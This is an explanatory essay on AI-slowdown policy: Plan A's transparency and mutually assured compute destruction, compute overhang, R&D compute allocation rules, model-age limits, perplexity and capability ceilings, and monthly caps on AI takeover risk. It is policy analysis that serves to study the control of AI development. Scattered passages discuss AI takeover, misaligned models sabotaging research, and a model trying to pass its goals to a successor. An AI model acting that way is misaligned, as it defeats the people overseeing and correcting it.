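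Whether openness helps cheats more than it helps safety depends on what a covert project lacks. Published methods could greatly help a project that has hidden a large cluster but employs few experts, but would do little for one that already has good methods and lacks chips. A defender of Plan A, replying to comments on LessWrong's copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), argues that compute would be the main obstacle, because a secret project would have at most a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that is right, published algorithms would help it only slowly. A breakthrough that needed very little compute would undermine this argument, and under total transparency everyone would learn of it at once.

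### Deciding what to ban

Rivals who can see each other's research still have to decide what to allow. Under the plan's rule, as quoted by Planned Obsolescence, the parties show each other all their research, and when one objects to another's work, they discuss it and may jointly prohibit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) questions whether the plan amounts to a deal and predicts that trying to follow it would not achieve its authors' goals. That doubt seems most justified here, because the plan describes in detail what each side may see but gives much less detail about how they would reach a decision.

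Some of the decisions would be difficult even for governments that trusted each other. The paper's examples include which capabilities are too dangerous and whether a line of safety research is worth the capabilities it adds. Another is how to treat a new architecture that learns from less data but is easier to interpret. Even if both governments could read all of the code, one might welcome the architecture as a safety improvement while the other might see a dangerous jump in efficiency.

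The outcome would then depend on the default rule for methods the governments haven't agreed on. If developers may use a method until both governments ban it, either government can keep it legal by refusing to agree. If developers may use only methods that both governments have approved, either can block one. MIRI's whitelist follows the second rule for training runs above its monitoring threshold. In Plan A, the consortium of governments decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and its default could affect the pace of AI progress more than any amount of transparency would.

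The argument for leaving this open is that nobody in 2026 can list the algorithms that will worry people in 2033. Transparency also makes vague principles easier to enforce, because informed outsiders can object as soon as a company violates the spirit of one. But transparency only helps once the parties have agreed on a principle.

### What builds up during a slowdown

An overhang of unused chips and methods can build up quickly. Suppose governments ban large training runs for six months, while the chips available to a developer grow fivefold per year and its methods become three times as efficient per year. The effective compute it could use grows 15-fold per year, or about fourfold in six months. When the ban ends, the developer can use all of this compute at once.

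Calero expects this kind of rapid catch-up after a short pause. Developers might soon be roughly where they would have been without the pause, but they would have skipped the intermediate models in which researchers could have noticed new dangers. He thinks a longer slowdown might weaken demand for chips. Plan A would get little benefit from this, because companies can keep selling the output of ever larger models and governments deliberately let the number of chips grow.

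Forethought compares this growth to building with dry tinder while a fire burns outside the city. The writer appears to be Tom Davidson. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) names him as the person worried about "dry tinder", and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) lists him among the plan's constructive critics.

Both groups worry about an intelligence explosion driven by software, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the improved systems do the same work faster, and the cycle continues until they far exceed human abilities. More chips would let a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so each round of the cycle would take less time.

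Forethought's calculation starts from the compute growth in Plan A, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude per year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 per year from 2034 to 2040. Using the middle of the second range gives:

- from 2030 to the start of 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, or roughly 100-fold;
- from 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold.

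Each tenfold increase in compute is supposed to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

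The growth rates and the factor of five are the plan's estimates, as Forethought reports them. Forethought chose the middle of the later range, combined the figures and used one year as the starting duration. The results are sensitive to these inputs. If each tenfold increase made the explosion only three times faster, the resulting speed-ups would be 9-fold and 81-fold. Keeping the factor of five, the speed-up by 2040 would be about 240-fold at the low end of the later growth range and about 1,600-fold at the high end.

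A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some work takes a fixed amount of time. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment to finish, more chips will not shorten the wait. If such unavoidable waiting made up 5% of a year's progress, making everything else 625 times faster would reduce the year to about 19 days, rather than 14 hours. The figure of 600 is best read as an upper estimate for a process without such delays. But 19 days would still leave governments very little time to understand what was happening and respond.

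Forethought also describes an overhang of methods. Under Plan A, companies publish algorithms that they may not be allowed to use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt every banned technique almost immediately. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another might start one first.

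How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, making a later one faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, the plan could create the danger it is supposed to avert. The objection is more serious because the authors think agreements tend to break down, so they have to plan for the conditions in which theirs might end.

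### Threatening to destroy the data centres

Plan A would address overhang through mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese military, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted permission from the other. If one side broke the agreement, the other would withhold permission and destroy the violator's data centres, removing the compute it needed for an intelligence explosion.

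For this to work, the other side has to notice in time. Forethought argues that a delay of a few days could be too long if an intelligence explosion takes only a week or two. A government might also tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps with help from millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses. Even if inspectors caught the government halfway through, it could copy out its new weights and algorithms before the missiles arrived. Plan A's public logs should help by letting many more people look for violations, but they would not help against unlogged activity.

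The attack also has to succeed quickly, because a country that planned to cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend the data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites. The arrangement is even harder with a third power. If Europe kept some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute alone and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

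Forethought mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first expects retaliation. Under MACD, fear of retaliation would instead discourage countries from punishing a violation. If China destroyed America's data centres for a violation, it would expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robot industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

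Carrying out the threat also might not help China win the race that followed. The plan lets countries keep some chips in cold storage, out of the threat's reach, in proportion to their holdings before the deal. By Forethought's figures, China would have about half as much compute as the United States in 2040 under Plan A, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed each other's data centres. A Chinese leader who was not deeply afraid of misaligned AI might prefer to race.

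Forethought suggests that hesitation could be avoided by letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval, but this would remove the last chance to stop a mistake. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that exposed data centres could encourage a country to strike first or to destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear powers can wait to be sure because some of their weapons would survive an attack, whereas data centres built to be vulnerable offer no such reassurance. A false alarm could also do more damage when countries have to respond faster.

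Forethought raised the overhang problem in comments on a draft of Plan A. Mowshowitz says Plan A answers it in the supplementary material and through MACD. That addresses the general worry about accumulating chips, but Forethought's three objections are about whether MACD itself would work. The doubt about political will looks hardest to remove, because better monitoring and missiles would not make a leader more willing to destroy most of the economy.

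### Holding back chips instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, governments would have roughly the same hardware as when they signed it. An intelligence explosion might still happen, but without hundreds or thousands of times as much compute.

Forethought accepts that software growth has two serious drawbacks. First, better methods may produce the opaque reasoning that Plan A tries to avoid. Forethought replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually, and could do so with help from less capable models whose reasoning they can still read. Second, better methods are more likely than new hardware to reach covert projects. Legal developers could reduce this risk by improving their security, choosing algorithms that work only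 at large scale, or designing software that runs badly on other people's chips.

The strongest argument for starting by restricting compute and letting algorithms improve is that this choice is easier to reverse. If software growth turned out to be too dangerous, governments could start building data centres again, although that would take time. If they had instead let hardware grow and that turned out to be too dangerous, they would have to destroy chips and factories that had become extremely valuable.

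Despite that asymmetry, discoveries are also hard to reverse, because governments can't erase knowledge of an algorithm the way they can dismantle a data centre. Every gain in efficiency also reduces the number of hidden chips needed for a dangerous model, which is why MIRI proposed banning research. Growth in legal hardware, by contrast, makes covert projects smaller relative to legal ones. If a government hid 1.5% of the world's chips in 2030, those chips would make up only 0.015% of a stock 100 times larger.

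Forethought is not sure which approach is safer, and thinks Plan A is unsure too. Forethought's case is strongest if agreements are fragile and MACD would fail. Plan A looks better if the agreement can last until researchers have solved alignment, or if opaque systems are much harder to control. Governments could also let hardware grow more slowly than Plan A does. At 0.2 orders of magnitude per year throughout the 2030s, compute would rise 100-fold by 2040 instead of 10,000-fold. Plan A estimates that a breakdown would then bring an intelligence explosion 25 times faster, rather than 600 times faster.

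## Limiting the compute and AI systems that developers use for research

Governments could slow AI progress without restricting the world's stock of chips by limiting how much compute developers use for research. They could also limit which AI systems help with that research. Either rule would apply to the whole process of building a model, of which the final training run is usually a small part.

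A limit on final training runs can miss growth in the compute used for research. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A cap set at the size of GPT-4.5's run would have allowed GPT-5 and all the experiments behind it. Calero thinks limiting R&D compute is the closest governments can get to a brake on the speed of AI development, because most algorithmic progress comes from R&D. He concedes that a cap on training runs would also slow research into methods that only work at scale, such as reasoning models.

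The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes using such limits only if companies cross certain thresholds. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, it would give them incentives to move compute and staff into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. The institute doesn't set the thresholds, and it expects that AI could still improve much faster than today under this approach.

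### Reserving compute for customers and safety

Under the AI Futures Project's allocation rule, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, including experiments, training runs and the AI systems that work as researchers. The company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

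The publication requirement exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Like Plan A's research transparency, it leaves companies little reason to pay for improvements that rivals can copy. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities research. Governments would raise the minimum once the published work seemed to be improving safety without adding much to capabilities.

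Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the proposal, had suggested a simpler split shortly before, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for all R&D. He guessed that they currently use "maybe half" for R&D and that the change would slow progress by 25% to 50%. He called the idea tentative but thought it would be easy to enforce, because officials would need only a rough picture of what each data centre was doing.

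### When the floor reaches 100%

Raising the inference floor to 100% would stop frontier companies from training new models or running experiments, because they would have to leave idle any compute they did not use for outside customers. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

Some progress would continue. Engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate training data early and store it for later. People could also keep devising algorithms on paper, although they could not test them on their company's computers. Chip factories would keep producing, so an overhang of computing power would build up that developers could use once the halt ended.

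A complete halt would also stop any safety research that needs the companies' own compute. The AI Futures Project would like to make an exception for this research, but that would require distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, a problem the 100% floor otherwise avoids.

### How much slower research would go

To estimate the effect of the 70/25/5 split, the AI Futures Project assumed that the split would begin at the Automated Coder milestone. It also assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities is 10%. The projections come from the team's forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones between Automated Coder and superintelligence.

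*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* uses a modified version of that model to examine a sudden cut in R&D compute. It estimates that a tenfold cut would slow progress from one capability milestone to the next by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The model treats AI development as one continuous training run, in which better software makes each new operation more valuable. Immediately after the cut, progress is ten times slower, because the developer adds only a tenth as many operations. But research output falls by less than compute does, so software improves faster than a tenth of its former rate, and the overall pace partly recovers. The developer also needs better software than before to reach the same capability, and further improvements get harder to find. Together, these assumptions imply a long-run slowdown of

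N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b)),

where progress becomes N times slower when compute falls by a factor of k. The value of a measures how strongly research output depends on compute, and b measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If b is very large, the slowdown approaches the full size of the cut. If b is zero, it equals the fall in research output, k^a.

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78. If companies now spend half of their compute on R&D, Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule would cut R&D compute by a factor of 2.5. Under the formula, progress would then be about half as fast (2.5^0.78 ≈ 2), which is the top of his range. The 70/25/5 split would cut the effective share fivefold, from 50% to 10%, and make progress about 3.5 times slower, or 2.4 to 4.3 times slower using the ends of the 80% interval.

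These figures are rough. They compare two developers whose compute stays constant after the cut, whereas real developers keep adding chips. The model's value for how strongly research depends on compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the current rate of software progress is even more uncertain. A reply on the same page gives about a fivefold slowdown if the tenfold cut comes two years before Automated Coder. The model also assumes that developers never have to restart training from scratch. This probably makes its estimates too low, because developers sometimes do have to restart, and that takes much longer with less compute.

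### Using only older models for research

The AI Futures Project offers an alternative to the inference floor. Developers could use an AI model in their research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. They could train new models and sell them immediately, but they could not use the newest models to build their successors.

The team projects that progress under an age limit would be faster than under the allocation rule at low capability levels, and slower at high levels. This is because an age limit has little effect on research when models improve slowly. If models' ability to do AI research doubled every nine months, developers would be working with assistants half as able as the newest ones. If it doubled every month, their assistants would be only 1/512 as able. The allocation rule, by contrast, takes away most of a developer's research compute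 from the first day, even if AI contributes little to research then.

The model-age rule may therefore be easier for sceptics to accept, since anyone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development should expect the rule to have little effect. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably be able to use each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders more time to respond.

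Auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, and would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. If the exemptions proved too complicated or too easy to abuse, governments could drop them. They could also limit AI-assisted safety research to a published compute allocation.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities could build up for months without real-world feedback on alignment, and that the end of training is hard to define. The first objection is only partly convincing because customers would be using the new models, though developers would still lack feedback on how those models behave as AI researchers. Defining the end of training seems the harder problem. If every update restarts the nine-month clock, a developer has a reason not to fix a fault in an older model.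 If updates never restart it, the developer can keep improving an old model with reinforcement learning and still use it for research. The rule would probably need to limit how much further training an old model may receive, like the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft.

Governments could restrict models by capability instead of age, allowing research only with models that score below a set threshold on tests. The AI Futures Project considers this more complicated, and thinks a permanently fixed threshold would work domestically only if it were fairly high. At the extreme, governments could ban all use of AI in AI research.

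Other proposals would change who may use a powerful model. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should prevent its own staff from using it, though Howard does not want to slow AI self-improvement. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that any company using a model internally must also offer it to researchers at rival companies. A better research assistant would no longer give its developer an advantage, so companies would have less reason to build one. According to the essay, this would probably speed up AI progress at first by helping companies that have fallen behind. Companies might also give rivals a weakened version or charge absurd prices. The proposal sets no limit on research, so it looks more like a supplement to a slowdown than a way to achieve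 one.

### Three limits in layers

Calero combines a yearly cap on each company's R&D compute with a tax below the cap and a separate cap on individual training runs. He would count every operation the company uses for R&D, including failed runs. He prefers this to counting dollars or hours of chip use because companies could manipulate those measures more easily, and they would affect some companies more than others.

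The yearly cap covers the thousands of experiments that a cap on training runs would miss. But it would let a company spend its whole allowance on one enormous run, and it would take time to work, because slower research only gradually affects how capable new models are. The cap on training runs would prevent such a run and take effect sooner. It also helps against false labelling, because one very large training run is harder to pass off as customer inference than scattered experiments are.

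The tax affects companies below the yearly cap. It starts only above a certain amount of compute, to spare small developers, and the rate rises as a company approaches the cap. As algorithms improve, companies will pay more for research compute, so a fixed tax rate gradually loses its effect. Calero sees some benefit in this weakening, because progress continues and less of an overhang builds up.

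A company could earn a higher R&D cap by getting approval for a safety case showing that it can manage faster progress, which would directly reward safety work. The limits could also change over time, on a schedule or through automatic triggers, though Calero does not specify the numbers.

### One company's budget under each rule

To compare the rules, the table applies each one to Anthropic's estimated 2025 compute spending of $6.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates, using press reports from near the end of that year, that about $4.1 billion went to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference. For Calero's proposal, the table assumes a cap worth $3 billion, although the real cap would be in FLOP.

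| Rule | Outside customers | Published safety research | Other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual budget | $2.7 billion | Not listed separately | $4.1 billion |
| Kokotajlo's 80/20 | $5.44 billion | No minimum | $1.36 billion |
| 70/25/5 | $4.76 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 100% inference floor | $6.8 billion, or idle chips | None | None |
| Nine-month rule | $2.7 billion | No minimum | $4.1 billion, with older models |
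| Yearly R&D cap | $3.8 billion, or other non-R&D uses | No minimum | At most $3 billion |

The 70/25/5 split cuts unpublished R&D to a twelfth of the original R&D budget. The nine-month rule does not change the budget, and its effect depends entirely on how much better the newest models are at research.

Suppose the tax starts at $1.5 billion of R&D compute. The rate is 25% on the next $0.5 billion, 50% on the $0.5 billion after that and 100% on the last $0.5 billion below the cap. A company using its full allowance would pay $875 million in tax. The last $0.5 billion of compute would cost $1 billion including tax, so a company that valued it at less than that would stop at $2.5 billion and pay $375 million in tax.

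The cap on training runs would matter if the company spent all $3 billion on training one model. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 30% of peak speed, that buys about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Calero's example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would forbid such a run, even though the spending fits within the yearly R&D cap.

A percentage limit also restricts a company less as it grows. OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A 70% inference floor alone would leave $15 billion for other uses, well above the $9 billion projected for its R&D in 2025. Adding the 25% safety minimum would leave $2.5 billion for capabilities. An absolute cap stays the same unless governments raise it, so it gives firmer control when compute is growing this fast. A simple inference floor would have to rise with the industry, or it might only return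 research spending to its level a year or two earlier.

### Where companies could shift the work

An inference floor requires companies to use most of their compute for inference for outside customers, whereas Calero's cap limits how much they use for R&D. The difference matters when a use is hard to classify, such as when a company's finance department uses a model to prepare its accounts. That is not inference for an outside customer, so under the floor it would come out of the remaining 30%. Under Calero's cap, it would count only if the results helped R&D.

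Synthetic data is a more serious case, because models generate it through inference and developers then train on it. Calero's general principle is to count any compute or API spending that a company controls and that benefits its R&D. This covers data that a company generates with its own model or with a rival's through an API, which lets customers use a model over the internet. The AI Futures Project is stricter about outside data and would have companies agree not to buy any that is AI-generated. Otherwise, a company could hire an outside firm to buy inference from it, generate and grade training examples, and send them back. The inference would look like serving customers even though it was for research.

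Logs of ordinary customer use raise a similar problem. A coding assistant serves paying customers, but its logs also record which solutions worked. Training on those logs would count as R&D. Calero doesn't discuss them, and his principle may not cover the compute that produced them, because the customer decides how to use the model. The AI Futures Project would close this gap by having companies agree not to train on customer data or on anything else they retain from outside inference. As worded, the ban would also prevent a company from training its models to avoid failures that customers had found.

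An outside contractor could still use its own chips to test new training methods and sell the code, which is not AI-generated data if people wrote it. Calero's principle would cover the contractor's experiments if the developer controlled the compute, but an independent firm that sold a finished method would be harder to cover. Governments would probably have to apply the limits to the contractor as well. Rented chips need a similar rule, since Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Counting the compute a company uses, rather than the compute it owns, would keep developers from avoiding a limit by renting.

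A company could double its allowance under a fixed cap by splitting in two, for example from $3 billion to $6 billion. Calero says that governments would have to prevent such splits or add up the compute of related companies. An inference floor is less vulnerable because it sets a percentage, and two halves that each devote 70% of their compute to customers still devote 70% in total. But an owner could move the research into a new company too small to count as a frontier developer, so an inference floor would also need rules on common ownership.

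A company might also report research as inference. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting inference compute from all the compute a company owns and comparing the remainder with its reported R&D compute. This would catch inconsistent accounts but not a false inference figure. The AI Futures Project would therefore place auditors inside companies to check that the customers are real, and would protect whistleblowers.

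### What would change between countries

The AI Futures Project wrote these rules for the US government. Kokotajlo thinks they would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy American methods and train on the outputs of American models. A single country could also adopt Calero's design, although he sees a future international agreement as one way to make it worthwhile.

For an agreement with China, the AI Futures Project would keep broadly similar limits but change how governments introduce and check them. The two countries might need more access to each other's companies to confirm how those companies use their compute, and would have to agree on auditors. Companies would have to be fully transparent about their research, instead of publishing only the safety share. An agreement that lasted years would give governments time to develop better rules, such as limits on risk.

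An immediate halt would be harder to arrange between rival governments than within one country. The United States could quickly impose a 100% inference floor domestically under threat of severe penalties. Two governments that distrusted each other might have to shut down most of their AI chips until each could check how the other was using its chips. With preparation, they could instead modify data centres to run existing models but not train new ones.

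The choice between a percentage and a fixed cap would also affect the balance between the United States and China. If every company follows the same percentages, the country with more compute keeps its advantage in research. A fixed cap restricts only the largest developers, and Calero warns that smaller ones could then catch up. China would probably prefer the cap for this reason, while the United States would have to give up part of its lead.

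## Freezing capability levels or capping risk

A compute cap can miss a dangerous system built with unusually good methods, and it can block a harmless one that exceeds the cap. Under a limit on capability or risk, developers could improve a model in any way that kept it below the limit, but they could not go past the limit even if they had used very little compute.

The AI Futures Project also prefers limits on risk because they would slow progress more at later stages, when extra time is more valuable because mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with alignment. If a company may spend only a fixed share of its compute on research, most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. A limit on risk would also reward precautions that a compute limit would not. For example, companies might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because this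 would lower each company's assessed risk. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor would also have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a compute limit would only slow the company's research.

Governments could set a ceiling on a model's general ability, thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, or a maximum risk for each developer. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but think defining capability thresholds still needs significant work.

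### A ceiling on general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. An agreement could prohibit any model that scores above a chosen value. The AI Futures Project would use such an index mainly to adjust its proposed compute limits. Its version would give more weight to risky abilities and include some private tests that companies could not prepare for.

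A fixed ceiling needs a fixed scale, but the publishers of these indexes have to replace their tests as models master them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to challenge models for years stop doing so within months. A similar index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has reached version 5.0.1. After each revision, governments would have to agree on what the old ceiling equals on the new scale.

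OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed common limits that would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

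where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

OpenAI calculated its scores on text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%. Small differences in the score can therefore accompany important differences in ability, so a ceiling would have to be precise.

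Pachocki would let developers pass the first limit once they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a method to succeed reading models' chains of thought. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he did not set the limit or a date.

Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would account for better training methods, which lower a model's perplexity even when compute stays the same. But it would cover only pretraining, the first, data-heavy phase of training. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set at GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

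Companies also use different training data, test data and ways of dividing text into tokens, so their scores are hard to compare. Governments could choose a common test text and score models per character, but they would have to keep the text out of everybody's training data. Even then, a better score might not mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that perplexity can be a poor guide when choosing between models. Pachocki himself would combine perplexity with other measurements. Mowshowitz considers it useful despite its faults, and notes that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative.

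OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week after Pachocki's essay, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become "relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify how to measure the gap between AI and human abilities, which would be difficult because people would struggle to write or mark questions well beyond them.

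### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Governments could restrict only abilities that might cause severe harm, such as designing biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or spreading to new computers without human help, and leave general ability alone. Crossing a threshold could trigger anything from stronger security to a complete halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal for American law on 30 November. Under it, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, mainly for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and risks to national security, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

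Developers often can't separate dangerous abilities from useful ones, which reduces how much harmless progress this design would permit. A model that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them or help criminals exploit them, and training that improves a model's general programming ability probably makes it better at both. If developers can't remove the dangerous ability, a threshold for cyberattacks would also limit programming ability.

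Capping risk also requires someone to think of each danger in advance. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear at the next range of scores and may not be testing for them. A ceiling on general ability offers some protection against unforeseen dangers, but it also stops more harmless work.

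### Where 1% a month comes from

The AI Futures Project would ideally adopt a maximum-risk rule. Independent assessors with employee-level access would study each company's safety case and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its estimated risk below a limit.

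To illustrate, the group suggests limiting the risk of AI takeover to roughly 1% per company per month. It supposes that there are three frontier companies and that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The chance of takeover during that period would be 75%, and regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

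The group does not show its arithmetic, but the figure follows if the risk is constant and independent across companies. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If r is the risk in each, the chance of avoiding takeover throughout is (1 − r)⁵⁴. Setting this to 60% gives

r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094,

or about 0.9% per month. The same calculation for a 75% total gives about 2.5%, so the limit would require each company to cut its monthly risk by almost two thirds.

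But 1.5 years is the duration at full speed, and a slowdown is meant to lengthen it. The table shows how the total changes with more time or more companies.

| Companies | Period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 42% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 60% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 3 years | 66% | 0.47% |
| 6 | 5 years | 97% | 0.14% |

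A monthly limit that stayed at 1% for years would therefore permit far more total risk than intended. Governments would need to set the total first, then recalculate the monthly limit whenever the number of companies or the expected duration changed. The AI Futures Project would already allow a higher limit in the later, more dangerous months.

The companies' risks may also overlap. If all three use similar methods, the same flaw could make all of their models dangerous at once. If they always failed together, a 1% monthly risk would add up to only about 17% over 18 months. But assessors can also share a mistake that makes every estimate too low.

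The group supposes that one country could achieve the 40% while racing another, but does not claim that this level of risk is acceptable. An international agreement could aim much lower. If governments wanted a total risk of 5% from six companies over five years, each company's monthly limit would be about 0.014%, or one in 7,000. Assessors probably could not tell a risk of one in 7,000 from one in 700.

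Other industries set limits this low. The American nuclear regulator's goal for damage to a reactor core, cited by the Existential Risk Observatory, is less than one chance in 10,000 per year. A company at 1% a month would have an 11% chance of causing a takeover each year, which is more than 1,000 times the nuclear goal, and the consequences would be far worse. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high". Nuclear engineers can draw on long records of pump and valve failures. No such record exists for AI takeovers, so a figure of 1% would mostly reflect the assessors' judgement. METR's existing risk report on frontier companies gives no numerical estimates.

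Assessors would also need to agree on when an AI takeover counts as irreversible. It could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or much later, after a billion people have died. The later point is easier to agree on, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene. Using the earlier point gives higher risk estimates for the same company.

The AI Futures Project lists several other weaknesses. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates. A government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove. A monthly limit would do little to encourage alignment research that takes years to produce results. Bias would probably be a bigger problem between rival governments, because each would suspect the other's assessors of favouring their own country's companies.

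The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits of developers above a compute threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause their work if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty doesn't define unacceptable risk with a single number, so the institutes would have to decide case by case, which could leave the United States and China arguing over each pause.

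### Testing before a model is finished

Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so inspectors may discover that a model exceeds the ceiling only after it exists, when somebody could steal it or use it secretly. Enforcing a ceiling therefore requires forecasts before training, tests during training, or both. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks before each training run and again before they use a model internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a separate team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint.

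Developers can track perplexity throughout a training run, as Mint's *Explained* notes, so they could stop as soon as it reached the limit. But they could not tell from the score which abilities the model had gained. Pachocki concedes that nobody could easily have predicted the scores at which earlier abilities appeared.

Testing abilities directly during a run is slower. A half-trained model has not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length, so testers would have to give a copy some post-training to get meaningful results. Each test would delay the run, and a dangerous ability could still emerge between tests. Governments could reduce that danger by stopping runs somewhat below the ceiling, but this would also prevent some harmless progress. They could use a compute threshold to decide which runs need such tests.

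### One model, several scores

Even a finished model may not have a single score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. A ceiling of 80% would have permitted or prohibited Astra depending on the harness.

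Testing every model with the same standard harness, the software that surrounds the model, is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score a model gets with a better harness seems more relevant for judging danger, since anyone with access to the model could build one. But people may invent a better harness months after inspectors have approved a model, and the model could then exceed the capability ceiling without further training. Approvals would have to expire, or inspectors would have to retest old models.

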